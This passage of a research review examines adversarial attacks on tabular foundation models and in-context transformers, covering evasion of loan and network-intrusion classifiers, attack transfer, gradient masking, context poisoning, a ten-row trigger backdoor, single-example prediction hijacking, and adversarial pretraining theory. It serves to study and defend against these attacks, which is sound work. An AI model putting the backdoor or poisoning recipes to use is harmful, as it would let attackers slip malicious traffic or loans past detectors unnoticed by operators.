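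A short search can make a model look more robust than it is. On CTU, a botnet dataset, Simonetto and colleagues found that RLN, a network with strong regularisation, had a robust accuracy of 94.0% after 100 iterations of MOEVA, 24.1% after 200 and 0% after 1,000. This evidence comes only from conventional networks, because CTU's 756 features are too many for TabPFNv2.

The number of context rows mattered less. Djilani and colleagues compared contexts of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 rows and mostly found small changes, though larger contexts tended to help slightly on URL. However, TabPFNv2's robust accuracy on LCLD dropped sharply as the context grew, so adding more clean rows is not a dependable defence. Djilani and colleagues suggest that sampling a few thousand rows from more than a million loans may lead to overfitting, but this does not explain why TabICL hardly changed with the same data.

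### Attackers who do not know the context

White-box access is a strong assumption for an in-context learner, because the context may be a lender's private records. Djilani and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack is when the attacker has the same network but not the full context. They gave the attacker's copy either a random tenth of the true context or 10,000 unused rows from the same training data. They crafted altered rows on that copy, then submitted them to the real model. Only LCLD and WIDS had unused rows, because the URL model already used all its data. The table shows recall after the attack.

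| Target | Tenth of the context | Fresh rows | Exact context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, LCLD | 46.0 | 32.6 | 9.2 |
| TabICL, LCLD | 43.4 | 27.9 | 10.1 |
| TabPFNv2, URL | 62.2 | – | 25.4 |
| TabICL, URL | 53.5 | – | 20.3 |
| TabPFNv2, WIDS | 36.9 | 35.4 | 30.8 |
| TabICL, WIDS | 50.4 | 40.3 | 30.5 |

Knowing the exact context helps an attacker most on LCLD. TabPFNv2 finds 59.6% of the unpaid loans without any attack. Measured from that baseline, an attacker with fresh rows does a little over half as much damage as one with the exact context, and an attacker with a tenth of the context does about a quarter as much. The paper's text claims that fresh rows are more effective than the exact context on LCLD, but its figures show the opposite. Keeping the context secret protects TabPFNv2 very little on WIDS, where an attacker with a tenth of the context still does 85% as much damage as one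 with all of it.

The comparison does not isolate the value of genuine context rows, because the tenth is much smaller than the fresh sample. Results also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points for TabPFNv2 with fresh rows on LCLD. Still, keeping its context private gives a lender some protection on one dataset and almost none on another, and the lender has no obvious way of knowing in advance which to expect.

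An attacker may not even need the same kind of model. The researchers took the rows that CAA had altered to fool one model and tried them on all the others. Transfer between TabPFNv2 and tree models works in both directions, though less well than a direct attack:

| Target | Altered rows made on | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | TabPFNv2 (direct attack) | 9.2 | 25.4 | 30.8 |
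| TabPFNv2 | XGBoost | 28.8 | 62.5 | 50.4 |
| TabPFNv2 | Random forest | 34.6 | 72.3 | 62.4 |
| XGBoost | XGBoost (direct attack) | 10.3 | 16.3 | 35.7 |
| XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| XGBoost | Random forest | 42.1 | 63.0 | 72.3 |

TabPFNv2 is a better stand-in for XGBoost than a random forest is on all three datasets. On WIDS, the two foundation models are the best stand-ins for XGBoost in the study. A foundation model needs no training on the task, so an attacker with a few thousand plausible rows and a downloaded copy of TabPFNv2 can start crafting attacks on a bank's XGBoost model straight away.

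Attacks transfer even better in the other direction, from some neural networks to TabICL. Rows made on the network VIME lowered TabICL to 8.8% on LCLD, and rows made on RLN lowered it to 17.5% on URL. The white-box attack on TabICL itself lowered it only to 10.1% and 20.3%. An attacker who knows everything about the target should do at least as well as one who has only a stand-in, so the white-box attack must have missed some adversarial rows.

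### Evasion compared with random noise

A model that changes its answer after an attack might do the same after any disturbance of that size, so Nassiri and colleagues compared their attack with random noise. They gave TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost 2,000 labelled rows of network traffic each and attacked test rows through a surrogate network that imitated each model. The attack followed the surrogate's gradient for 50 steps. For the random noise, they drew each feature's change uniformly between −ε and ε. The gap is the difference between the two rates of changed predictions, and is meant to measure how much the attacker gains from choosing a direction.

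The surrogate's predictions matched its victim's on about 98 to 99% of clean rows, and the victims' predictions never changed when a row was left unchanged, so poor imitation and unstable predictions can explain little of the results. The researchers attacked rows from both classes, but only those that the victim had classified correctly.

| Dataset | Model | Largest reported gap | Radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
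| CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.380 | 0.20 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL | 0.351 | 0.05 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.385 | 0.30 |
| N-BaIoT | TabPFN-2.5 | 0.543 | 0.30 |
| N-BaIoT | TabICL | 0.514 | 0.50 |
| N-BaIoT | XGBoost | 0.520 | 0.10 |

A gap of 0.543 means the attack changed 54 more predictions per 100 rows than noise did. The three models have similar gaps on both datasets, and Nassiri and colleagues conclude that this kind of evasion is not specific to in-context learning.

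A model with a small gap can still be vulnerable. TabICL's gap on CIC-IDS2017 shrank from 0.351 at ε = 0.05 to 0.006 at ε = 0.50 because, at the larger radius, noise alone changed its predictions almost as often as the attack did. On N-BaIoT, the same model showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of only 0.001 at the smallest radius.

The control is also somewhat weaker than its equal radius suggests, because uniform noise changes each feature by only ε/2 on average, while an optimised attack can change every feature by the full ε. Part of each gap could therefore come from the size of the change rather than its direction. Noise that randomly added or subtracted exactly ε from each feature would separate these two effects.

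A more serious limitation is that the attack's only feasibility rule is that each feature must stay within its observed range. Results on the CTU dataset, which has 360 rules such as a limit of 1,500 bytes per packet, suggest how much this matters. With all the rules enforced, CAPGD failed on every row for all five networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested. With only about 32 enforced, it cut VIME from 95.1% to 11.3%. Another attack, MOEVA, still lowered VIME to 40.8% and TabNet to zero with all the rules enforced. The rates that Nassiri and colleagues report are therefore best read as measures of the model's sensitivity, as they say themselves, and an attacker who has to send real packets would probably achieve less.

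### When gradients mislead the attack

A bachelor thesis from Leiden University, *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026), gives much clearer signs that gradient attacks underperform on in-context learners. Scholten attacked TabPFNv2 at a range of L-infinity radii using two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, projects back into the ε-ball after each one, and repeats the process from random starting points.

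On small synthetic datasets, TabPFNv2 resisted FGSM better than logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) when ε exceeded 0.5, but this advantage disappeared under PGD. Compared with two small neural networks, TabPFNv2 was the most robust under FGSM but the most vulnerable under PGD up to about ε = 0.7. That comparison used only 25 test rows per dataset. PGD also succeeded at smaller radii as the number of features rose from 5 to 25. This is expected because the norm lets the attacker move every feature by ε.

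On Wisconsin, a real dataset of breast tumours, TabPFNv2 seemed robust even to PGD. At ε = 0.5 the attack fooled it on 24 of the 142 test rows, compared with 94 for logistic regression and 101 for the SVM. Scholten then gave TabPFNv2 the rows that had fooled the two linear models. The counts in the last two columns are derived from the reported transfer rates.

| Radius ε | TabPFNv2 fooled by direct PGD | By rows made on logistic regression | By rows made on the SVM |
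|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 24 | 91 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 117 | 120 |
| 1.00 | 56 | 129 | 129 |

TabPFNv2 misclassified three rows before any attack, so a few of the transferred attacks' successes may be errors it would have made anyway. This hardly affects the comparison, because at ε = 0.5 attacks computed on a linear model, which takes moments to fit, caused about four times as many errors as attacks using TabPFNv2's own gradient.

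This pattern is called gradient masking. The model appears robust because its gradients are a poor guide to the adversarial inputs that exist close by. Scholten did not test what causes it. One possible cause is the weighted vote over context rows, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a single row holds most of the weight. A linear model has no such flat regions, and its gradient points the same way everywhere. Extra random restarts helped PGD more than extra steps did, which is also consistent with masking, since a new starting point may lie where the gradient is more informative.

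The result does not hold on every dataset. Scholten repeated the transfer test on four more, using only FGSM to save computation. On Spambase, a collection of emails, 96% to 99.9% of the rows that fooled the linear models also fooled TabPFNv2. On the radar dataset Ionosphere, the rate was only 31% to 46% at ε = 0.25 but rose to 82% to 85% at ε = 1. The other two datasets had too few successful attacks for a firm conclusion. All of these datasets are small and numerical, and the attacks have no domain constraints.

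### Whether in-context learners are more fragile

Djilani and colleagues first describe tabular foundation models as about as vulnerable as tree models and deep networks, and sometimes more so, but their conclusion calls them "significantly more vulnerable than specialised models". The second claim is true when the comparison is with STG, the best specialised model, but XGBoost and most of the other networks are also far more vulnerable than STG. When the study's nine models are ranked by recall after CAA, TabPFNv2 comes fifth on LCLD, fourth on URL and sixth on WIDS, and TabICL is within one place of it on each dataset.

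These rankings depend on how hard each model was to attack with the available tools. Tree models faced only the MOEVA half of CAA, since they have no gradients, and this flatters them in at least one case. The random forest kept 27.5% on LCLD under direct attack, three times as much as TabPFNv2, but rows made on VIME reduced it to 6.5%. Taking the most damaging single source of altered rows for each model gives a fairer comparison:

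| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 9.0 | 25.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 8.8 | 17.5 | 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 10.2 | 16.3 | 35.7 |
| Random forest | 6.5 | 48.3 | 11.0 |
| STG | 52.6 | 56.9 | 63.6 |

On this evidence, in-context learners are about as fragile as the tree models they compete with. XGBoost is slightly more robust than both foundation models on two datasets and less robust on URL, while the random forest is far more robust on one dataset and less robust on the others. The gaps reported by Nassiri and colleagues also support this, as do the Wisconsin results, where transferred rows fooled TabPFNv2 about as often as direct attacks fooled the linear models. The true figures for the foundation models may be lower than the table shows, because longer searches and transferred rows did considerably more damage, but longer searches also hurt the conventional models.

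STG is much more robust on the same data, even without adversarial training, but it is somewhat less accurate overall. On URL, its Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for errors in both classes and equals 100 for a perfect classifier, is 83.9, compared with 92.8 for both foundation models. On WIDS, it is 36.3, compared with 43.0 for TabPFNv2 and 42.0 for TabICL.

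## Attacks on the context rows

An attacker who can write to the lender's records can leave the application alone and change the rows that the model compares it with. The linear-attention model is a useful place to start, because its prediction is an explicit sum and the effect of one altered row follows directly:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ y_i x_iᵀ Γ x

### How far one row can move a prediction

Suppose the attacker wants to change the output by Δf and can edit the features of one row, whose label y is 1 or −1. Adding a vector v to that row's features changes the output by

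(1/N) · y · vᵀ Γ x

The size of vᵀ Γ x is at most ‖v‖ · ‖Γx‖, and it reaches this maximum only when v lies along the direction of Γx. The shortest edit that achieves the change therefore has length

‖v‖ = N |Δf| / ‖Γx‖

With N = 100, Δf = 1 and ‖Γx‖ = 5, the length is 20. In the regression tasks that Anwar and colleagues use, each row has 20 features drawn from a standard normal distribution, so an ordinary row has a length of about √20 ≈ 4.5. The edited row would be more than four times as long, so even a crude check on feature values would detect it.

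Without such a check, the attacker can make v as long as necessary and force any output. If a rule limits the edit to length r, changing one row can shift the output by at most r‖Γx‖ / N. For r = 1 and the same query, this bound is 0.05 with 100 rows and 0.0005 with 10,000. Editing K rows multiplies the bound by K, so the largest possible shift is proportional to the share of rows edited, K/N.

The best edit depends on the query, so the attacker has to know the query in advance. The same edit also shifts the prediction for any other query x′, by

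Δf · (Γx)ᵀ(Γx′) / ‖Γx‖²

If Γ is a multiple of the identity matrix and x′ is an unrelated random query with 20 features, the prediction for x′ typically changes by about a fifth of Δf, in either direction. Hijacking one prediction therefore changes the others too, but by much less.

Anwar and colleagues prove more generally that an attacker can make the trained linear model produce any chosen value by replacing any single example, and this holds at every stage of training. The attacker can use ordinary random features and calculate the label needed, or choose any nonzero label and calculate the features. A check of only the labels or only the features would therefore miss an attack made through the other. The proof does not guarantee that the attack works when both must stay within their normal range.

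They attribute the weakness to the learning rule, since a single gradient step cannot identify and discard an outlier. Ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, has the same weakness because its predictions are also linear in the labels.

### Hijacking larger transformers

The formula doesn't describe transformers with GPT-2's architecture, so Anwar and colleagues used gradients to attack them. They picked some of the 40 examples in each context at random, set the features or labels under attack to zero, and then adjusted these values to bring the prediction close to a chosen wrong target. Changing the features of one example was enough to bring an eight-layer model's prediction very close to the target. When they changed labels, they usually needed to change several examples.

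Ignoring the labels may be riskier than this suggests. The same kind of attack also did much worse against ordinary least squares when it changed one label than when it changed one row of features, even though a large enough change to one label can force least squares to give any output. The search therefore probably stopped too early there, and it may have done so against the transformers too.

A longer context made the transformers more robust when the number of attacked examples stayed fixed, but made little difference when the attacked share stayed fixed. The limit K r‖Γx‖ / N for linear attention has the same pattern, although the researchers did not restrict the size of each edit.

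An attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights has less control over the prediction. Anwar and colleagues altered the features of three examples to hijack one transformer, then gave the altered context to another that differed only in its random starting weights. With three or six layers, the second model also produced something close to the target value, but the attack transferred less well between larger models. Anwar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that large transformers trained in the same way can learn different in-context algorithms. Secret weights offer less protection against damage than against control, because an attack that misses its target can still ruin the prediction. A tabular model whose weights anyone can download doesn't have this protection.

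Adversarial training, with five gradient steps of the attack for each training task, made the transformers much more robust. Models trained with three altered examples also resisted attacks that altered seven. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training after normal training worked about as well as adversarial training from the start. Clean accuracy fell slightly when models trained against attacks on features and moderately when they trained against attacks on labels. Training against one kind of attack gave only modest protection against the other.

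A defender with a frozen model can't use this method, but it shows that in-context learning doesn't have to be so fragile, at least for linear regression. The same architecture can learn a more robust rule if its training includes attacks.

### Misleading a model with true examples

An attacker may also mislead a model using only correct statements. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example with GPT-2, which normally completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". When the prompt began with enough repetitions of a sentence saying that Nadal is not good at basketball, the model answered "basketball". This took 2 repetitions for the 12-layer version, 8 for the 24-layer version and 11 for the 36-layer version. The deeper versions are also wider and have more weights, so this comparison alone doesn't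 show that depth caused the difference.

To isolate the effect of depth, Li and colleagues analyse linear transformers that classify points by which side of a plane they lie on. The attacker projects the query onto the plane, gives the resulting point the label of the side opposite the query, and fills the context with N copies of this row. A point on the plane has no true side, so the label is correct only in that it would be right for a point just across the plane. The copies also have to override the model's prior knowledge. The planes in its training tasks share an average direction, so it can often classify a query correctly without any context.

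A linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent on its context. Li and colleagues show that the best step size shrinks as L grows and as n, the number of context rows during training, grows. They then derive an upper bound on the error under attack:

error ≤ c₁ − c₂ (1 − a/L)^L

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, and a is proportional to Nd/n apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. More copies increase a and raise the bound, while longer training contexts reduce both. More layers lower the bound, but with diminishing returns. If a = 0.5, the term (1 − a/L)^L is 0.50 for one layer, 0.56 for two and 0.60 for eight, and it never exceeds 0.61.

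Their experiments suggest that the error itself falls with depth, which a falling upper bound alone doesn't prove. In the linear transformers they trained, accuracy dropped towards 50% as they added copies. Deeper models kept higher accuracy, and accuracy fell more slowly in models trained on longer contexts.

Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth. This is probably compatible with Li and colleagues' result, because the attacks differ. Li and colleagues built the misleading row from the query and the true boundary, using the same recipe for every model. Anwar and colleagues optimised each attack against the model it targeted and did not require the altered examples to be true. Extra layers may help a model resist a fixed attack without helping it against an attacker who searches for its weaknesses. The regression tasks in Anwar and colleagues' study also had no common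 average direction, so the models had no prior answer to fall back on.

### Wrong labels and triggers in network traffic

Nassiri and colleagues tested context attacks on TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, using the two traffic datasets from their evasion experiment. Each context held 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious rows, and each result is an average over five trials.

| Attack | Measure | TabPFN-2.5, CIC-IDS2017 | TabICL, CIC-IDS2017 | TabPFN-2.5, N-BaIoT | TabICL, N-BaIoT |
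|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, 20% | Clean accuracy | 0.989 | 0.882 | 0.996 | 0.869 |
| Backdoor, 0.5% (10 rows) | Attack success rate | 0.959 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Boundary selection, 20% | Clean accuracy | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The label-flipping attack relabelled malicious rows as "benign" and had little effect when it flipped few labels. With 10% of labels flipped, both models still classified more than 99% of the CIC-IDS2017 test rows correctly. At 20%, TabICL lost more than a tenth of its accuracy on both datasets, but the loss varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 7 points on CIC-IDS2017.

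Averaging over neighbours would explain this pattern. If the percentage refers to the whole context, as it does for the backdoor, flipping 20% relabels 400 of the 1,000 malicious rows. A malicious query whose neighbours were all labelled malicious before the attack would then get a vote of about 0.6 for "malicious", which is correct but close to the threshold. At 10%, the vote would be about 0.8, well above the threshold.

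The backdoor needed far fewer rows. Ten rows with the trigger and the label "benign" were enough to get at least 95.9% of triggered malicious rows classified as benign. On CIC-IDS2017, the success rate reached 100% for both models once 2% of the rows were poisoned. Clean accuracy on that dataset was above 99.8% even with 20% poisoned, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not notice the attack. The choice of features for the trigger also made little difference.

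The weighted vote suggests why ten rows with a trigger achieve what hundreds of flipped labels do not. Flipped rows are scattered among correctly labelled rows with similar features, which usually outvote them. Rows with the trigger resemble one another and any query that carries it. Suppose the shared trigger raises the similarity score between such a query and each poisoned row by 8, compared with every other row. Softmax then gives each poisoned row e⁸ ≈ 2,981 times the weight of an ordinary one. The ten poisoned rows together receive

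29,810 / (29,810 + 1,990) ≈ 94%

of the vote, and all ten have the label "benign". A query without the trigger gets no such boost. If it were equally similar to every row, the ten would receive only 0.5% of the vote.

Nassiri and colleagues did not examine the models' attention, so this explanation is untested. The attack's success rate of 0.997 on TabICL suggests that the model compares a query with its nearest rows rather than with class averages, a question that clean accuracy could not settle. A vote among the nearest rows would explain that rate directly. Ten rows move the average of about 1,000 benign rows by only 1% of their distance from it, which could redirect a query only if the trigger lay extremely far from all the other rows.

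A simple check on feature ranges would catch the ten-standard-deviation trigger. The researchers also list weaker triggers, which add between 0.25 and 8 standard deviations, but report no success rates for them, so it is unclear how well a less conspicuous backdoor would work on these models.

XGBoost, the comparison model, kept an accuracy of 0.998, and the backdoor never succeeded against it, but the researchers trained it on clean rows for both attacks. The comparison therefore confirms only that the attack acts through the context, and it is little evidence of which kind of model is safer. In earlier work that the researchers cite, poisoned training data did plant strong backdoors in XGBoost.

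### Choosing which genuine rows to include

For the selection attack, Nassiri and colleagues scored each candidate row by its distance to the nearest row of the other class:

d_i = min over j with y_j ≠ y_i of ‖x_i − x_j‖

They filled up to 20% of the context with the lowest-scoring rows, taking equal numbers from both classes, and chose the rest at random. TabPFN-2.5's accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 fell from 0.998 to 0.996, and no model's accuracy changed by more on any dataset. Accuracy on the 10% of test rows closest to the other class did not decline steadily. XGBoost, which this time was trained on the selected rows, was equally unaffected.

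This selection rule may be closer to good data curation than to an attack, because correctly labelled rows from both sides of a boundary show the model where the boundary is. The rule also doesn't depend on the query, whereas Li and colleagues build their misleading rows around the query and place them all on one side of the boundary. An attacker who wanted a particular malicious connection to pass could choose the genuine benign rows most similar to it and leave out similar malicious ones, but nobody tested that here.

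Two details of the experiment further weaken the null result. The researchers measured distance before standardising the features, so features with large numerical ranges dominate the ranking, and the chosen rows may not be near the boundary the models use. The datasets are also so easy that 80% of a normal context probably gives the models more than enough information. Nassiri and colleagues limit their conclusion to the rule they tested and name other rules that might work better, such as choosing rows by time or device.

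### Perturbations designed around the readout

Biloš and colleagues based their perturbations on their simple rules for how each model uses its context. They also refitted two conventional models, XGBoost and a small neural network (an MLP), on each corrupted context. The backdoor experiment lacked this comparison. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points, averaged over 24 classification datasets.

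| Perturbation | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | XGBoost | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub poison | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Rank warp | 8.0 | 10.1 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| SVD burial | 8.3 | 5.0 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Boundary poison | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Centroid injection | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Hub poison flips the labels of the context rows that are closest on average to other rows. The foundation models lose more than the MLP, so the researchers conclude that they are especially sensitive to it. But the difference is at most 1.1 points, and XGBoost loses more than any of them. In a larger comparison on 49 datasets, TabPFNv2 lost 2.6 points to hub poison and XGBoost lost 4.6. This is weak evidence that the attack exploits the vote itself. A stronger test would flip the rows with the highest attention weights, since distance between raw features predicts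 those weights poorly in TabPFNv2.

Rank warp replaces each value with its rank in its column. In the lender's table, incomes of 28,000, 31,000, 45,000 and 62,000 would become 1, 2, 3 and 4, which keeps their order but removes the distances between them. TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lose about twice as much as the MLP. On 16 datasets that include categorical columns, their losses rise to 17 and 21 points.

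Mitra loses almost nothing because it first converts every feature to quantiles, so it never relies on the original distances. TabPFNv2 also receives a quantile version of the table, but it receives versions that keep the distances too. The protection is specific to this perturbation, since hub poison and SVD burial still hurt Mitra.

XGBoost lost 7.6 points under the rank procedure, although erasing distances should hardly affect a decision tree, which splits on order alone. It lost nothing under cube warp, another transformation that preserves order. The rank procedure therefore probably changed something besides distances, and that change may also account for some of the damage to TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2.

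SVD burial splits the table into directions of high and low variance, then shrinks the strongest quarter tenfold and enlarges the rest tenfold. It isn't purely an attack on the context, because it alters the query rows too. This follows the detailed description in the appendix, but a shorter definition there describes a change to the queries alone. XGBoost and the MLP lose more than any of the three foundation models, so this is a general weakness. The effect also depends heavily on six datasets of handwritten digits, without which TabPFNv2's loss shrinks from 8.3 to 3.5 points.

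Boundary poison flips labels near the decision boundary, and centroid injection adds a mislabelled row at the centre of a class. Neither lowers average accuracy much, though average accuracy is a poor measure of attacks on one chosen prediction.

In a further test, Biloš and colleagues kept the true labels and changed only the features of the context rows. They moved the rows in directions that have no effect on ridge regression, a linear model. Ridge regression's accuracy stayed the same, while TabPFNv2's fell by 4.7 points. A defender who screened the context with a linear model would miss this attack.

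### Random errors and chosen errors

In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) flipped up to 35% of the labels in a synthetic context of 6,000 rows, and TabPFN's performance did not fall. They chose which labels to flip at random, so this result does not conflict with a backdoor that needs only ten rows.

Their measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive row a higher score than a random negative one. Random flips leave this almost untouched in principle. If a row's true probability of being positive is p and a share ρ of all labels is flipped at random, the probability of seeing a positive label becomes

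p′ = (1 − 2ρ)p + ρ

With ρ = 0.35, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.62 and a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.38. Their order is unchanged, and both stay on the same side of 0.5. A model that learned p′ perfectly would have the same ROC-AUC but be much less confident, which would matter to a lender that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities.

The experiment was also an easy case because only 2 of the 16 features carried any information about the label, and 6,000 rows are plenty for learning a pattern in two features. Hu and Ghelichi found that the model's attention stayed on those two features despite the noise. They used only synthetic data and say that tests on real tables are still needed. Random flips also don't represent errors that follow a pattern, which real records may contain. For example, one branch of a bank might record late payments incorrectly.

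Flips in one direction are harder to average out, even if the attacker picks the rows at random. If 40% of positive rows become negative and no negative rows change, p′ = 0.6p. A row then needs a true probability above 0.83 to be classified as positive. That would matter little on the traffic datasets, where most rows clearly belong to one class, but it could matter a lot for loans.

Wrong labels do far more damage when an attacker chooses which ones to flip for a particular query. Suppose a prediction is a vote spread evenly over 50 of the 6,000 context rows, all correctly labelled positive. If 35% of all labels (2,100) are flipped at random, the expected vote for "positive" is 0.65, and the chance that it falls below one half is about 1%. An attacker who knows which 50 rows count can change the prediction with certainty by flipping 26 of them, or 0.4% of the context.

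## Whether a better context could make a frozen model robust

Context tuning, or changing the context rows to protect a frozen model against altered queries, works only if four premises are true:

1. Some context makes the frozen model robust.
2. The defender has a procedure that finds such a context.
3. The model stays robust against an attacker who knows the finished context.
4. The loss of clean accuracy is acceptable.

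Tuning the context can make a frozen model robust only if a robust context exists, and experiments on real models can't easily settle whether one does. The search may miss a better context, or the attack used to test a context may be too weak to expose its flaws. A mathematical model avoids both problems if it is simple enough for us to work out the best possible defence and the worst possible attack. Kumano (2026) analyses such a model in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*.

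### The best clean rule and the best robust rule

In Kumano's setting, each task has two equally common classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1. The rows of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and a covariance matrix Σ that both classes share. The attacker can move the query by an L2 distance of up to b in any direction, but cannot change the context rows. There are no domain rules.

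A linear rule with weights h predicts the sign of hᵀx. The most damaging move is directly against h, and it lowers the score of the correct class by b‖h‖. The robust accuracy of the rule, counting both classes, is therefore

Φ( (μᵀh − b‖h‖) / √(hᵀΣh) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The numerator is the average score after the attack and the denominator is the spread of the scores. Setting b = 0 gives clean accuracy. The formula assumes an attacker who knows h exactly, so knowing the finished context would not help the attacker any further.

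Without an attacker, the best weights are Σ⁻¹μ. With an attacker, they are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where the budget determines τ through the equation τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = b. A larger budget gives a larger τ. The budget must be smaller than ‖μ‖, because otherwise the attacker could move both classes to the same place.

If the features are independent and feature i has variance λ_i, its weight changes from μ_i/λ_i to μ_i/(λ_i + τ). The clean rule gives a large weight to a feature with a tiny variance, even if the classes differ only slightly on it, because the difference is consistent. But an attacker can easily erase a difference that small. Adding τ to the variance reduces the weight of these features most.

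No rule, linear or not, does better than the robust weights h. Suppose the attacker moves every query of class y by −yτh, a distance of exactly b. The class centres are then ±(μ − τh) = ±Σh. The best rule for two Gaussian classes with these centres and covariance Σ has weights Σ⁻¹(Σh) = h, so even a defender who knew this attack in advance could do no better than h. Kumano credits earlier work with this result and uses it as the target that an in-context learner should reach.

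### What pretraining achieves with clean rows

Kumano asks whether one frozen network can find the robust rule for each new task from clean context rows. Each task has its own random rotation of the two clouds, so the useful directions differ between tasks, but μ and Σ are otherwise the same. The network is an L-layer linear transformer. During adversarial pretraining, it receives N clean rows and an attacked query for each of T tasks.

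The network can build the weights for a query from two averages over the context. The average of y_i x_i estimates μ, and the average of x_i x_iᵀ estimates S = Σ + μμᵀ. In a simple version of the network, one layer can produce a multiple of μ, two layers can combine μ with Sμ, and each extra layer adds a term with the next power of S. The robust weights need r of these terms, where r is the number of different variances among the directions in which the classes differ. The theorems therefore assume at least r layers (L ≥ r), which is sufficient but not always necessary.

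Under these conditions, the adversarially pretrained network approaches the best possible robust accuracy on tasks it has never seen. With high probability, its excess error is at most a constant times

1/√T + 1/N

so both the number of pretraining tasks and the number of context rows have to grow. The weights stay the same for every task.

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) had already given evidence of such transfer for a single-layer linear transformer. Kumano points out that the analysis allowed only two feature scales, one large and one small. It also bounded the average margin by which the network gets the right answer under attack, and a good average margin doesn't guarantee good robust accuracy.

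With unlimited tasks and rows, standard pretraining, which includes no attacked queries, instead teaches the network to return Σ⁻¹μ. If b > 0 and r ≥ 2, the network's robust error stays above the optimum by a fixed amount that more data cannot remove. If r = 1, all the relevant variances are equal, so Σ⁻¹μ and (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ point in the same direction and standard pretraining is already optimal.

These theorems describe networks whose weights minimise the training loss, which ordinary training may not achieve. Kumano proves that an idealised form of gradient descent reaches this minimum only for two layers and r ≤ 2, and only when it trains a single matrix in the last layer. Generative AI supplied key steps of the proofs, which Kumano reports checking independently. Experiments on synthetic data agree with the theorems. With 100 features and r = 10, an adversarially pretrained network with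 ten layers almost reached the best possible robust accuracy, and one with two layers came close. A ten-layer network with standard pretraining remained far below it.

### The cost in clean accuracy and context rows

In the same theory, when b > 0 and r ≥ 2, the best clean rule and the best robust rule point in different directions, so no single set of weights can be optimal for both. Kumano proves that the adversarially pretrained network then loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy, even with unlimited tasks and rows. This trade-off comes from the data and the attack budget, so any defence that reaches the robust optimum by changing the context will lose clean accuracy too.

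The table shows accuracy in percent for ten-layer networks that Kumano pretrained on 1,000 synthetic tasks, with an attack budget of b = 0.8.

| Context rows | Standard, clean | Standard, attacked | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6 | 63.5 | 84.8 | 67.8 |
| 100 | 98.0 | 45.1 | 93.6 | 76.6 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 45.1 | 94.0 | 77.6 |

With standard pretraining, robust accuracy was lower at 100 and 1,000 rows than at 10, although it varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation at 1,000 rows was 13 points). This is probably because more clean rows let the network estimate the fragile rule, Σ⁻¹μ, more precisely. The same effect might explain why TabPFNv2 lost robust accuracy on the loan dataset LCLD when Djilani and colleagues gave it more context rows. The comparison is loose, however, because Kumano pretrained a separate network for each context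 length.

A robust rule also takes more rows to learn. In Kumano's analysis, when there are many features, a linear transformer needs only one row to come within a fixed distance of the best possible clean accuracy, but it needs a number of rows proportional to √d to come that close to the best robust accuracy, where d is the number of features. This holds for the best possible weights at any depth, so more pretraining can't remove the difference. The result assumes that ‖μ‖ grows like √d and that the attacker's budget is only a constant amount below ‖μ‖. Under these conditions, a single row points close enough to the class centre to classify clean queries, but the attacker can cancel almost all of the difference between the classes, so even a small error in the direction of the weights matters.

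The trade-off also appears in less idealised networks. Kumano pretrained six-layer transformers with softmax attention on compressed image features, then tested them on pairs of classes not used in pretraining. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

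Adversarial pretraining puts τ into the weights. If a frozen model had only standard pretraining, the defender would have to put τ into the context rows instead.

### A noisy context that produces the robust rule

The following example is constructed for illustration and does not come from Kumano's paper. Imagine an idealised learner that estimates the class centre μ̂ and the covariance Σ̂ from whatever rows it receives, then uses the weights

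Σ̂⁻¹μ̂

With many clean context rows, the learner returns Σ⁻¹μ, the fragile rule. Now the defender changes only the context, adding independent noise with mean zero and variance τ to every feature of every row and keeping the true labels. The noise averages out, so μ̂ is still μ, but the covariance becomes Σ + τI. The learner therefore returns (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, the best robust rule.

Suppose there are two independent features, with

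μ = (1, 0.2), Σ = diag(1, 0.01), b = 0.3

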